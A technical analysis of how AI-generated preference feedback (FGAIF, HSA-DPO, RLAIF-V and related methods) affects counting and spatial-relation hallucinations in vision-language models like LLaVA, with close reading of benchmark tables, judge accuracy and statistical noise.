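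Conventional error bars are unreliable at this scale because they rest on the central limit theorem, which describes averages over many observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small test sets and found that the error bars were usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer et al. also argue that each sub-task needs its own analysis, so the 84 other questions in MMHal-Bench don't make the score on its 12 counting questions more reliable.

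Both sizes of the original LLaVA model scored 0 on every question about absent objects, so the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for right-or-wrong scores, allows a true success rate of up to 24% when a model gets none of 12 questions right.

*Aligning with Your Own Voice* provides a more direct check by testing the released LLaVA-RLHF models again on MMHal-Bench, also with GPT-4 as the grader.

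| Question type | 7B, original | 7B, new run | 13B, original | 13B, new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent objects | 1.83 | 2.42 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Counting | 1.92 | 1.42 | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| Spatial relations | 2.25 | 3.17 | 2.33 | 2.42 |
| All 96 questions | 2.05 | 2.06 | 2.53 | 2.14 |

The 7B model's overall score is almost unchanged, but its relation score is almost a point higher. The 13B model's score on absent objects is a point lower, slightly below the 1.75 that Sun and colleagues reported before preference training. Across all eight question types, repeating the test changed scores by an average of 0.62 points at 7B and 0.73 at 13B, ignoring direction, which is more than the 0.35 and 0.56 points from preference training. Some of this may come from different settings or a different version of GPT-4, but those differences affect comparisons between papers too.

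Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, ran several hallucination benchmarks twice on the same models, with different random seeds. MMHal-Bench had the lowest correlation between runs, at 0.88, which they attribute mainly to its use of a language model as the grader. Its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human judgements. Both figures are for the whole benchmark, and scores for single question types are probably less stable.

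Yu and colleagues included the 13B LLaVA-RLHF and the original LLaVA in MHumanEval, which uses human labels. Out of 146 answers, those with an object error fell from 46.6% with the original LLaVA to 37.7% with LLaVA-RLHF (68 to 55 answers), those with a wrong position from 21.2% to 17.8% (31 to 26), and those with a wrong number from 19.9% to 18.5% (29 to 27). Wrong numbers were about as frequent as before, with no sign of the large deterioration in Sun and colleagues' counting score.

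This comparison starts from the original LLaVA, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of better supervised data and a newer language model. Another weakness is that about two thirds of the questions come from MMHal-Bench, which is harder on the original LLaVA by design. Together, the results are compatible with persistent counting errors, but the case for entrenchment is weak.

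Small categories can even produce what looks like a replicated result. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* also reports scores for three newer preference-training methods applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B: POVID, SENTINEL and its own AVES-DPO. On the 12 counting questions in MMHal-Bench, the untrained model scored 2.33 and the trained ones scored 1.25, 1.08 and 0.83. But all three drops are measured from the same baseline, so a single lucky run of the untrained model would produce all of them. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions about number barely changed, going from 80.7% to 79.1%, 82.9% and 81.0%. At 13B, the two methods with results both scored slightly higher than the untrained model on MMHal-Bench counting. The 7B models may have become worse at open counting while still recognising a correct number, but 12 questions are too few to tell.

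### Three reward models in FGAIF

LLaVA-RLHF's reward model gives a single score to a whole answer, so the model being trained doesn't learn which statement was wrong. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) divides the feedback by location in the answer and by error type, and uses AI models to produce all of it. The model it trains has the same 7-billion-parameter architecture as the smaller LLaVA-RLHF.

Jing and Du first sampled detailed descriptions of 3,500 COCO images and split them into sub-sentences. ChatGPT turned each sub-sentence into atomic claims of three types: objects, attributes and relations. For "a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it", the claims are that there is a couch, there is a cat, the couch is red, the couch is velvet, and the cat is lying on the couch. LLaVA-1.5 then checked each claim against the image. They expected a model to hallucinate less in these short checks than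 in long descriptions. A sub-sentence counts as wrong for a type if LLaVA-1.5 rejects at least one of its claims of that type.

Three reward models learned to predict these labels, one for each type. In the last stage the student described 14,000 images, and PPO trained it on the combined reward

$$r_t = -\sum_{l \in \{o,a,r\}} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(t = T_i)\, w_l\, r_l^i$$

where $t$ is a token's place in the answer, $K$ is the number of sub-sentences, and $T_i$ is the place of the last token of sub-sentence $i$. The output of the object, attribute or relation model for that sub-sentence is $r_l^i$, and $w_l$ is the weight of that type. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t=T_i)$ is 1 at the end of a sub-sentence and 0 elsewhere.

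A description that puts the mug on the wrong side therefore receives a penalty right after that statement, even if it is the best description of the image overall. This works only if the judge, LLaVA-1.5, detects the error. If it labels the wrong position as correct, the relation model learns to treat such errors as correct too.

### Relations improved, by an uncertain amount

FGAIF scored 3.33 on MMHal-Bench's spatial relation questions, compared with 2.00 for the original LLaVA-7B and 2.25 for LLaVA-RLHF 7B. It also scored higher on questions about absent objects, with 3.58 compared with 0 for LLaVA-7B and 1.83 for LLaVA-RLHF.

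The better baseline for the effect of the AI feedback is probably Sun and colleagues' supervised 7B model, not the original LLaVA. Without reinforcement learning, Jing and Du's model scored 1.76 overall and hallucinated in 67% of answers, the same as that supervised model. Their model's POPE score differs somewhat (81.0 against 82.7), so the match isn't conclusive. If training did start from the supervised model, the relation score rose from 2.17 to 3.33, or from 26 points to 40 out of 72.

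A gain of 14 points is larger than any change in the LLaVA-RLHF table, but it amounts to only a handful of answers. FGAIF's lead over LLaVA-RLHF is less certain. Jing and Du's figures for LLaVA-RLHF match the original ones almost exactly, so they probably copied them. FGAIF's lead shrinks from 1.08 points to 0.16 when compared with the 3.17 that LLaVA-RLHF 7B received in the later run. MiniGPT-4, an early model without this kind of training, scored 3.67 on relations in Jing and Du's table.

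The ablations test whether each kind of feedback contributed.

| Version of FGAIF | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| All three reward models | 3.09 | 36% |
| Without the relation model | 2.64 | 44% |
| Without the attribute model | 2.56 | 45% |
| Without the object model | 2.31 | 56% |
| One general reward model | 2.41 | 60% |
| No reinforcement learning | 1.76 | 67% |

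Removing the relation model lowered the overall score by 0.45, which is evidence that feedback on relations was useful. Jing and Du don't break the ablations down by question type, but the totals limit how much of each loss one type can explain. Without the relation model, the total over 96 questions fell by about 44 points. The full model had only 40 points on spatial relations, so at least four of the lost points came from other types of question. Removing the object model lowered the total by about 75 points, of which at most 43 could have come from questions about absent objects. Either feedback on one type of error also helps with others, as it would if errors occur together, or part of these differences is noise from the test.

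The FGAIF version with one general reward model also learned from AI labels, but its feedback took roughly the same form as LLaVA-RLHF's. It scored much lower than the full version, so separating the feedback by type and place probably explains a good part of FGAIF's success. The FGAIF and LLaVA-RLHF experiments also used different training prompts and numbers of images. FGAIF's lead over LLaVA-RLHF therefore isn't evidence that AI judges are better than human ones.

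A larger test supports the claim that accuracy on relation questions can improve. The AVES-DPO method in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* has two Qwen3-VL models judge relations such as "behind" and "on the left side of", and keeps only the labels on which they agree. On AMBER's 1,664 relation questions, it raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 58.5% to 66.6% at 7B and from 63.0% to 77.5% at 13B, with a standard error of only about 1.2 points for each figure. These questions test only contact between objects, not left and right.

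SENTINEL, by contrast, targets object hallucination. It raised the 7B model's accuracy on AMBER's existence questions from 87.4% to 91.4%, but accuracy on relation questions fell from 58.5% to 48.7%. At 13B, relation accuracy rose slightly, from 63.0% to 65.6%. Feedback on objects can coincide with a substantial loss on relations, but it doesn't always.

### Counting inside FGAIF's attribute score

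Jing and Du group some of MMHal-Bench's eight question types into three categories and leave out the rest. Their "attribute" score averages the attribute and counting questions, which can hide a large difference between the two. In their table, LLaVA-RLHF 7B has an attribute score of 2.42, the average of 2.92 on attribute questions and 1.92 on counting questions.

FGAIF's merged score is 3.21, so its counting and attribute scores must add up to about 6.42. Since neither can exceed 6, the counting score could be anywhere from 0.42 to 6. A fall in counting seems unlikely, because a score below the supervised model's 1.83 would require an attribute score above 4.58, and the best attribute score in Sun and colleagues' results for 11 models is 3.42. The published figures don't show whether counting held steady or improved.

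If it did improve, direct feedback on numbers may not have been the reason. Jing and Du's prompt for ChatGPT contains five worked examples, and none includes a claim about a number. In one, the sentence "A horse and several cows feed on hay" yields the object claims "There is a horse", "There are cows" and "There is a hay". These claims omit "several", and the line for attributes is empty. If ChatGPT followed this pattern, "Four apples lie on the table" became "There are apples" and "Apples are on the table". Both claims are true of the kitchen photograph, so LLaVA-1.5 could accept them without receiving the wrong number. ChatGPT may still have included exact numbers in other cases, since the prompt doesn't forbid it.

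AVES-DPO also omits quantities from its list of attributes, which covers colour, material, posture and condition, and its pipeline excludes scenes with several objects of the same class. The 7B model's accuracy on AMBER's number questions rose only from 80.7% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on relations, which the judges did check, rose by eight points.

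## HSA-DPO: counts improved and relations improved little

Jing and Du's published scores for FGAIF combine counting with other attributes, but HSA-DPO, another method from 2024, has a separate result for numbers. HSA-DPO stands for hallucination severity-aware direct preference optimization, and its loss accounts for how serious the errors in an answer are. Xiao, He and colleagues (2024) used it to train the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*. On AMBER's yes/no questions, the trained model improved most on existence and number, and only a little on relations and actions.

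### From GPT-4's labels to preference pairs

Xiao and colleagues started with 6,000 answers from the model they wanted to train. Of these, 5,000 were detailed descriptions of photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have drawn boxes around parts of each image and described the contents. The other 1,000 answered questions that need some reasoning about an image. GPT-4V checked the reasoning answers against the images. GPT-4 checked the descriptions from text alone, using a list of the human annotations that gave a phrase, position, width and height for each box.

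Most judges aren't given object coordinates. With them, GPT-4 can check whether the mug is left of the apples by comparing two numbers, and it can count apples by counting boxes. But two-dimensional coordinates don't show which of two objects is in front, and an annotator may have drawn one box around a whole group of apples.

GPT-4 tagged each wrong sentence with an error type (object, attribute or relationship), gave a reason and rated the severity. Wrong positions are relationship errors. None of the three definitions covers numbers, so it is unclear which tag a miscount such as "four apples" should get. Xiao and colleagues later group number with existence under object hallucinations, which suggests that they considered a miscount an object error. They also instructed GPT-4 to tag a description only when it was very confident, so it may have left subtler errors untagged.

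Next, they trained a smaller model, the 40-billion-parameter InternVL-Chat-Plus, to produce the same kind of tags, reasons and severity ratings for single sentences without the boxes. They tested this detector on text segments that people had labelled. The published percentages fit a test set of 150 segments, 81 of them with an error, which gives the following counts.

| Error type | Segments with this error | Detector named the right type | GPT-4V named the right type |
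|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 40 | 37 | 19 |
| Attribute | 22 | 7 | 12 |
| Relationship | 19 | 9 | 15 |

GPT-4V looks better than the detector on relationships, but it flagged almost everything, including 54 of the 69 correct segments. The detector flagged only 10 of the correct segments and found 72 of the 81 errors. It recognised object errors much better than the other two types. An error with the wrong tag can still lead to a correction, so the table doesn't show how many of the 19 relationship errors the detector missed altogether. The number could be anywhere from zero to nine.

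In the last step, LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrote each flagged answer using the detector's findings. This produced about 8,000 pairs, with the rewritten answer as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one. Ideally, the two answers differ only where the detector found an error. If the detector misses a wrong count, the count stays in both answers, whereas in sampled pairs a wrong count can appear in the chosen answer alone.

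### The severity weight

GPT-4 rated each error as minor (1 point), moderate (2) or major (3), and the detector learned to do the same. The severity $S$ of an answer is the sum of its points divided by its number of sentences. In a five-sentence answer, a single minor error gives $S = 0.2$, a moderate one 0.4 and a major one 0.6. The loss multiplies the rejected answer's term by $S$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\rho(y_w) - S\log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\right]$$

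With $S = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. Xiao and colleagues wanted to penalize answers with more serious errors more strongly, so that training would correct those errors first.

The HSA-DPO rubric lists slight colour differences and small size inaccuracies as minor errors, and invented central objects as major ones. Moderate errors typically include misplaced objects that are not the focus of the scene, and one example in the prompt rates a tennis racket in the wrong hand as moderate. A mug on the wrong side of the apples would therefore probably be moderate. The rubric has no entry for numbers, so their rating has to be inferred. Four apples instead of three would probably be minor, because the scene as a whole stays the same, but a number that matters more to the scene could get a higher rating.

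The weight has a side effect. $S$ exceeds 1 only if an answer averages more than one point per sentence, so for most answers the push against the rejected text is weaker than in ordinary DPO. Text that both answers share also no longer cancels. Suppose both begin with the same words $a$ and continue with $c_w$ and $c_l$. The expression in the inner brackets is then

$$(1-S)\log\rho(a) + \log\rho(c_w) - S\log\rho(c_l)$$

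where the last two terms refer to the probability of each continuation after $a$. In ordinary DPO the first term is zero. Now suppose both answers open with "Four apples lie on the table", and the only error the detector finds is an invented knife further on, which it rates as major. With five sentences, the shared opening has a weight of 0.4, and the loss falls as the wrong count becomes more probable. Xiao and colleagues did not measure this effect. It was evidently not strong enough to stop the number score from rising.

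### Far fewer invented objects

Xiao and colleagues report that HSA-DPO cut the share of Object HalBench answers with an invented object by 76.3% and the hallucination rate on AMBER by 36.1%. Their results table implies larger reductions of 89% and 63%, so the reported figures may come from earlier results.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-13B | After ordinary DPO | After HSA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | 46.3% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
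| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 36.4% | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| AMBER, coverage | 51.0% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| POPE, hardest questions, F1 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.9 |

The ordinary DPO column shows the results of training on the same pairs without the severity weight. If each of the 300 Object HalBench images has one answer, training on the pairs reduced the answers with an invented object from 139 to 20, and adding the weight reduced them to 16. The detector had a much larger effect than the weight, because when LLaVA rewrote the answers without being told where the errors were, training on those pairs only lowered the rate of answers with an invented object to 42.1%.

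The trained model also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, examined this trade-off in four other preference-trained models, all based on the 7B LLaVA-1.5. Lee made the untrained model stop its descriptions early enough to match each trained model's coverage. On COCO photographs, early stopping alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the drop in invented objects for three of the four models. On AMBER, it reproduced 20% of the drop for a model that had lost 1.8 points of coverage and about 100% for one that had lost 6.7. HSA-DPO, which Lee did not test, lost 3.7 points, so some of its improvement may also come from describing less.

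### Number and existence gained most

A model can't improve its score on yes/no questions by leaving details out, because the question supplies the detail. Xiao and colleagues chart F1 scores on AMBER for six types of question: existence, attribute, state, number, action and relation. The trained model beat the original on all six. Scores rose most for existence and number, and only a little for relation and action.

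This result is evidence against any general claim that AI feedback leaves counting errors unchanged. The training data was labeled by AI, and the score on the test's separate number questions was among those that rose most. It is less clear whether the student model got better at counting.

The F1 score is one reason for doubt. As *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) explains, AMBER's F1 treats "no" as the positive answer because it is correct when the question contains a false detail. A model that says "no" more readily will reject more false numbers even if it counts no better. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) gives an example, using a method without preference labels. With this method, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 82.4% of the false numbers instead of 59.5%, and F1 rose from 70.6 to 80.7. If half the numbers in the questions are true, these scores imply that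 the model also accepted fewer of the true ones, about 78% instead of 91%. Accuracy would then have risen by about five points, half as much as F1.

HSA-DPO may not have made the student say "no" more often, though. On POPE's hardest questions about objects, the student's share of "yes" answers rose from 43.3% to 56.2%. The precision and recall figures imply that it answered "yes" to about 22% of the questions about absent objects, up from 8% before training, even though it had become much less likely to invent objects in a description. This increase is hard to reconcile with the improvement on AMBER's existence questions, which seem to ask only about absent objects. Precision and recall for the number questions would show whether the student rejected more false numbers without also rejecting more true ones.

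Counting scores can also improve without feedback on counts. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes SENTINEL, which uses two object detectors to check only whether the objects in a sentence are present in the image. SENTINEL still raised the number F1 of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 74.2 to 81.6. Xiao and colleagues used the same base model, so a good part of HSA-DPO's gain on numbers could have come from feedback on objects. They did not test this by training a version without the corrected counts.

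In MMHal-Bench, the model has to produce the number itself. Xiao and colleagues report scores on it by question type for LLaVA-1.5 and for a second student, Qwen-VL-Chat. They don't break down the scores of the untrained LLaVA-1.5-13B, so the first row below comes from a separate run in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*.

| Model | Counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.58 | 1.92 |
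| LLaVA-1.5-13B after HSA-DPO | 1.92 | 2.08 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat after HSA-DPO | 2.67 | 3.00 |

The counting score rose by four points out of 72 for one model and fell by four for the other. A single answer could account for either change. The AMBER result is therefore the main evidence that HSA-DPO helps with numbers, and it measures how well a model recognises a false number rather than how well it counts when no number is suggested.

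### Why relations improved less

Xiao and colleagues write that the gains on relations and actions were small, likely because their preference data contained few relationship errors and because such errors are inherently harder to fix than object errors.

The first explanation is plausible but incomplete, because relationship errors may have been scarce in the pairs but not in the answers. In the human corrections to Muffin's answers in *RLHF-V*, wrong positions were somewhat more common than wrong numbers. Xiao and colleagues took their description prompts from *RLHF-V*, so their answers may have had a similar mix. If so, GPT-4 or the detector probably missed many of the relationship errors or left them untagged because of low confidence. Better error detection would then help more than adding images, which would add relationship pairs only slowly.

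Some evidence suggests that relations are not simply too hard. In *TARS* (2025), ordinary DPO raised the relation score on AMBER from 45.5 to 58.8 for a 13B LLaVA model, though only from 58.6 to 59.7 for the 7B version. AVES-DPO also achieved a large gain in relation accuracy at 13B. However, before preference training, the 13B model had an F1 of about 45 and an accuracy of 63%, which suggests that it said "yes" too often. Some of the improvement in F1 may therefore reflect a change in how readily it says "yes".

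Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the total number of pairs fixed and varying the share with a relation error, using human-checked labels. If the relation score rises steadily with that share, scarcity was the main problem. If it stays flat, the errors are hard to train out of the student. Repeating the experiment with the detector's labels would show how much harm the judge's mistakes do. Other groups have since produced pairs built to contain relation errors, which makes this test feasible.

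AMBER's relation questions don't test left and right, but HSA-DPO's labels did cover positions, so the student may have improved in ways that AMBER doesn't measure. The rises on MMHal-Bench's spatial questions are consistent with that but too small to establish it.

### The same pairs with new judges

*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, November 2026) reused 8,386 preference pairs that Xiao and colleagues had released. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini first judged whether each rewritten answer was a clear improvement. A pair passed if either judge approved it, and 7,818 pairs (93%) passed. LLaVA-1.5-7B tried to repair the rest, and a third judge approved 244 of the repairs.

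This approval rate is weak evidence that the pairs are good. If each judge wrongly approved 30% of the bad pairs, independently of the other, 51% of the bad pairs would pass under the either-or rule, compared with 9% if both judges had to approve. The verdicts also depended on the prompt. Adding two text-only worked examples to it raised the number of rejected pairs from 568 to 1,254.

The check was also poorly suited to finding leftover counting errors. The judges decided whether the rewritten answer reduced the tagged errors without adding an important new one, so they had no reason to reject a pair if both answers contained a wrong count that the detector had missed. GPT-4o mini also received the images at a low-detail setting, which probably made small or crowded objects harder for it to see.

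Alqahtani and colleagues then trained the 7B LLaVA-1.5 on the original pairs, with and without the severity weight. In another version, they used the checked pairs and applied severity differently, requiring the student to separate the two answers by a wider margin when the error was more severe.

| Model | Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, coverage | POPE, hardest questions, F1 |
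|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0% | 35.9% | 51.7% | 84.18 |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.7% | 25.2% | 49.9% | 83.88 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.0% | 25.1% | 50.0% | 83.91 |
| Checked pairs with margin | 36.0% | 25.5% | 49.6% | 83.87 |

All three trained models invented fewer objects in their descriptions, but none did better than the untrained model on POPE. Hallucinations on Object HalBench fell much less than in Xiao and colleagues' results. Their student model was larger and trained for two passes over the data instead of one. It had probably also generated its own rejected answers, whereas the 7B model's came from another model.

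The severity weight made no visible difference here. The margin was very unlikely to make one either, because with the chosen settings even the most severe rating shifts the value inside the logistic function by only 0.05. Alqahtani and colleagues ran each version once and report no error bars, so the checked pairs' two-point lead on Object HalBench may be due to chance.

The study's own severity rubric lists a wrong count of something central as a major error, while the original rubric leaves numbers out. But the training runs used the severity scores that came with the released pairs, and the study reports no results for counts or relations.

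## RLAIF-V: feedback from open models of similar ability

HSA-DPO took its first labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4V. RLAIF-V, also from 2024, uses only open models, and the judge is either a larger model related to the student or the student itself. Yu and colleagues report some of the largest reductions in invented objects of any preference-trained model, but they don't separate the remaining errors into those about objects, counts and positions. Readers can learn about counts and positions only from the scoring rule, some small categories in the appendix and later tests by other groups.

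### Four rounds of claim checking

An answer loses a point for every claim the judge rejects, and only answers with different scores can form a preference pair. Yu and colleagues trained each student for four rounds. Each round used 4,000 prompts and made four passes over the resulting pairs with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$.

A small Llama 3 model splits the answers into claims without being given the image. Its instructions exclude opinions but not numbers or positions. In one example, the claim that a clock reads around 11:20 becomes a question about whether it shows that time. A claim such as "Four apples lie on the table" should therefore reach the judge with its number intact, which was doubtful in FGAIF.

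Checking single claims worked much better than scoring whole answers. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs from claim checks and 66.7% of the pairs from the judge's overall scores. A student trained on the claim-based pairs invented objects in 20.6% of its descriptions, compared with 53.1% for one trained on the overall scores.

The 96.7% is the share of pairs in which people find the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one, so ties count as agreement. It also covers all kinds of error, and a judge could reach it while doing poorly on the few pairs that differ mainly in a number. It is therefore not the judge accuracy $q$ for counts.

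### Two answers that differ only in a number

Suppose the student describes the kitchen photograph twice, once correctly with three apples and once incorrectly with four. The descriptions are otherwise identical, and the judge accepts everything else in them. The judge then answers two questions about the apples, with four possible outcomes.

| "Are there three apples?" | "Are there four apples?" | Scores (three, four) | Result |
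|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0, −1 | "Three" becomes the chosen answer |
| yes | yes | 0, 0 | No pair |
| no | no | −1, −1 | No pair |
| no | yes | −1, 0 | "Four" becomes the chosen answer |

Let $a$ be the probability that the judge accepts the right number and $b$ the probability that it rejects the wrong one. If the two verdicts are independent, a correct pair forms with probability $ab$ and a reversed pair with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. Among the pairs that do form, the judge's accuracy is

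$$q = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

A judge that says "yes" to most numbers might have $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$. It produces a correct pair 27% of the time, a reversed pair 7% of the time and no pair 66% of the time. Its $q$ is 0.79, so the few pairs it produces push the student in the right direction. $q$ falls below 0.5 only if $a + b < 1$, which means the judge accepts the wrong number more often than the right one. Discarding ties therefore makes persistence more likely than entrenchment, because most of the judge's failures produce no training data.

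However, the verdicts may not be independent. A judge that counts three apples as four will reject "three" and accept "four", so one mistake reverses the pair. If a judge regularly undercounts in crowded scenes, $q$ could be well below 0.5 for those images even if its average over all images is high.

This risk is greater when the student is also the judge. If it miscounts the apples in an image and answers "four" seven times out of ten, it will probably also rate "four" as correct, and DPO will then make the wrong number more likely.

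How often this happens depends on how well the judges answer questions about numbers, and there is little evidence on that. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that vision-language models were generally weak on AMBER's yes/no questions about number and state, and better on those about actions. They suspected that training data describe actions in more detail. Yu and colleagues decided not to use GPT-4V to grade their own benchmark because it kept misjudging which objects were present and how many there were. Yet in their human evaluation, LLaVA-NeXT, the judge for their 7B student, hallucinated in 53.4% of answers, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V. LLaVA-NeXT may still be more accurate on short yes/no questions than in its own descriptions.

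Real pairs also differ in much more than a number. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VaPR*, measured how many words must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer in a pair into the other. The average was 62 for RLAIF-V's pairs and 6 for pairs they made by changing selected details. So a wrong count in an RLAIF-V pair is usually one of many differences, and the label often depends on the others.

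### No credit for correct details

The score only subtracts points, so "Three apples lie on the table" and "Some apples lie on the table" both score 0 if the judge accepts them, although the first contains more information. If the student gets the number wrong half the time and the judge catches every wrong number, the vague answer beats the numerical one in half the comparisons and ties in the rest. Training on these comparisons would teach the student to avoid numbers even if the judge counts perfectly, and counting errors would fall without any improvement in counting.

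Yu and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the share of claims that the judge rejected. Extra correct claims improve an answer's score under this rule, but they can also make a serious error count for less. With this rule, agreement with people fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the trained student invented objects in 27.1% of its descriptions instead of 13.3%. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how much correct detail the students gave under either rule.

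The length filter offers only partial protection, because a student can fill its response with statements that the judge never checks. In one published sample, the trained 7B model describes a truck carrying "numerous people" and then mentions the scene's lively atmosphere. "Numerous" can hardly be a wrong count, and the claim splitter should drop the remark about atmosphere as opinion.

### Large gains on objects, smaller gains elsewhere

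The 7B student is LLaVA 1.5, and the 12B student is the self-judging OmniLMM.

| Measure | 7B, before | 7B, after | 12B, before | 12B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | 54.5% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 4.5% |
| MHumanEval, answers with any hallucination | 67.1% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 35.6% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 63.5% | 32.3% | 36.5% | 32.3% |
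| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 73.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| AMBER, yes/no F1 | 77.7 | 84.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 |

For the 7B model, answers with an invented object fell by 81%, but answers with any hallucination fell by only 34% in the human evaluation. Wrong answers to AMBER's yes/no questions fell by about an eighth, from 26.5% to 23.2%. The corresponding reductions for the 12B model were 77%, 32% and 11%. The 12B model started from a much better level, so self-judging can evidently reduce invented objects without a stronger model to learn from.

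The small rise in the 7B model's AMBER accuracy hides a large shift in how it answers. AMBER's F1 treats "no" as the positive answer. If $N$ is the share of all questions to which the model correctly answers "no", and $E$ is the share it gets wrong, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2N}{2N + E}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{F_1\,E}{2(1-F_1)}$$

By this calculation, correct "no" answers, which reject a false detail, rose from 46% to 63% of all questions, while correct "yes" answers, which accept a true one, fell from 27% to 14%. The untrained model correctly accepted a true detail in 27% of the questions, so at least that many contain one, and the trained model must have rejected at least about half of the true details. The 12B model shows no such shift, and its correct "yes" answers stayed at 28% to 29%.

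This matters for counting because AMBER's existence questions appear to ask only about absent objects. If so, the questions about true details all concern attributes, including number, or relations, and the losses must be among those questions. The losses may have cancelled all the gains on attribute and relation questions. Overall, the model answered about 470 more questions correctly, and a rise of less than ten points on the 4,924 existence questions would account for all of that improvement. The untrained 7B model had room for such a rise, since it scored 87.4% on existence in the tests in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*.

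Published results split by question type would need to include more than F1. Peng and colleagues found that SENTINEL raised F1 on all six AMBER question types, but *Aligning with Your Own Voice* reported separate tests in which the 7B model's accuracy on relations fell.

### Outside tests of the released 7B model

Lee tested the released 7B model on POPE. On questions about randomly chosen objects, its share of "yes" answers fell from 40.6% to 33.5%, and its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. Lee then made the untrained model answer "yes" as rarely as the trained one by adding a constant to its odds of answering "yes". Its accuracy came within 0.2 points of the trained model's, and the two models gave the same answer to about 97% of the questions. On this test, training seems to have done little except change the model's threshold for answering "yes".

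Wadhawan and colleagues tested the same model on CV-Bench, a benchmark of counting and spatial questions. Because the questions are multiple-choice, reluctance to say "yes" should matter less. The model's score fell from 62.1% to 59.8%. This is the most direct published evidence that counting or spatial errors became more common after RLAIF-V training, but it is weak. CV-Bench combines both skills in one score, so the fall could come from either. They also tested only improvements for statistical significance, so the 2.3-point fall could be due to chance.

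Other models in the comparison give some support. SIMA and CSR, two 7B models that also learned from comparisons of their own answers, fell to 60.1% and 61.1%. HA-DPO and POVID, whose rejected answers came from large proprietary models, stayed at 62.0% and 62.3%. But the 13B versions of SIMA and CSR scored 62.6% and 62.4%, about the same as the 62.5% for the 13B model without preference training. If feedback from open models harms counting or spatial skills, the harm may be limited to smaller models.

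### What the appendix shows about relations

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, RefoMB, with 120 images and 360 prompts. GPT-4 compares each of the tested model's answers with one from GPT-4V, using a human-corrected description of the image that averages 706 words. The trustworthiness score is the share of comparisons in which the tested model hallucinates less, so a score of 50% means it is level with GPT-4V. One of RefoMB's eight categories is relation reasoning.

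| Relation reasoning, trustworthiness | 7B, before | 7B, after | 12B, before | 12B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set, 14 prompts | 33.3% | 42.0% | 33.3% | 57.1% |
| Test set, 38 prompts | 36.8% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 56.6% |

The 7B model's gain on the test set is one prompt. The 12B model gained more than 20 points on both sets. Over all 52 prompts, its gain is a little more than two standard errors if the two scores are independent, so it is probably real. The gain suggests that a model can improve its answers about relations when it is the only judge of them.

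However, the relation category includes social relationships as well as spatial ones, such as whether the people crossing a street are a family. Scores in small categories are also noisy. When the trained 7B model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward derived from its own DPO training, its relation score rose to 63.4% on the 14 development prompts but fell to 38.2% on the 38 test prompts.

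A model can also win these comparisons by leaving things out. In one published example, two models describe the positions of the people in a picture of a woman at a desk. GPT-4V writes that she faces the viewer, which is wrong because she is looking down at a book. The trained 12B model puts her at the desk and does not mention which way she faces. GPT-4 rates this answer as more accurate and more helpful.

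RefoMB has no separate category for counting. At least one question about the number of people falls under logical reasoning, which has 11 prompts and also covers mathematics and computer code. The appendix lists MMHal-Bench scores by question type only for models before RLAIF-V training. OmniLMM scored 2.42 out of 6 on counting and 3.42 on relations. After training, 31 of its 96 answers still contained a hallucination, and these could include anywhere from almost none to all of the 24 answers about counting and spatial relations.

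### Why the gap doesn't prove persistence

Answers with invented objects fell by 81%, while answers with any hallucination fell by 34%. This gap would be expected if wrong counts and positions persisted, but there are other possible explanations. Object HalBench covers only common objects, so the students may have stopped inventing chairs and cups but still invent rarer things. The human evaluation also consists mostly of harder questions, from MMHal-Bench.

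Rates per answer also understate progress when answers contain several errors, because an answer counts as hallucinated if even one error remains. If errors occur independently, the share of answers without an error is $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the average number of errors per answer. Under this assumption, the 7B model's overall $\lambda$ falls by 47%, from 1.11 to 0.59, and its $\lambda$ for invented objects on Object HalBench falls by 86%.

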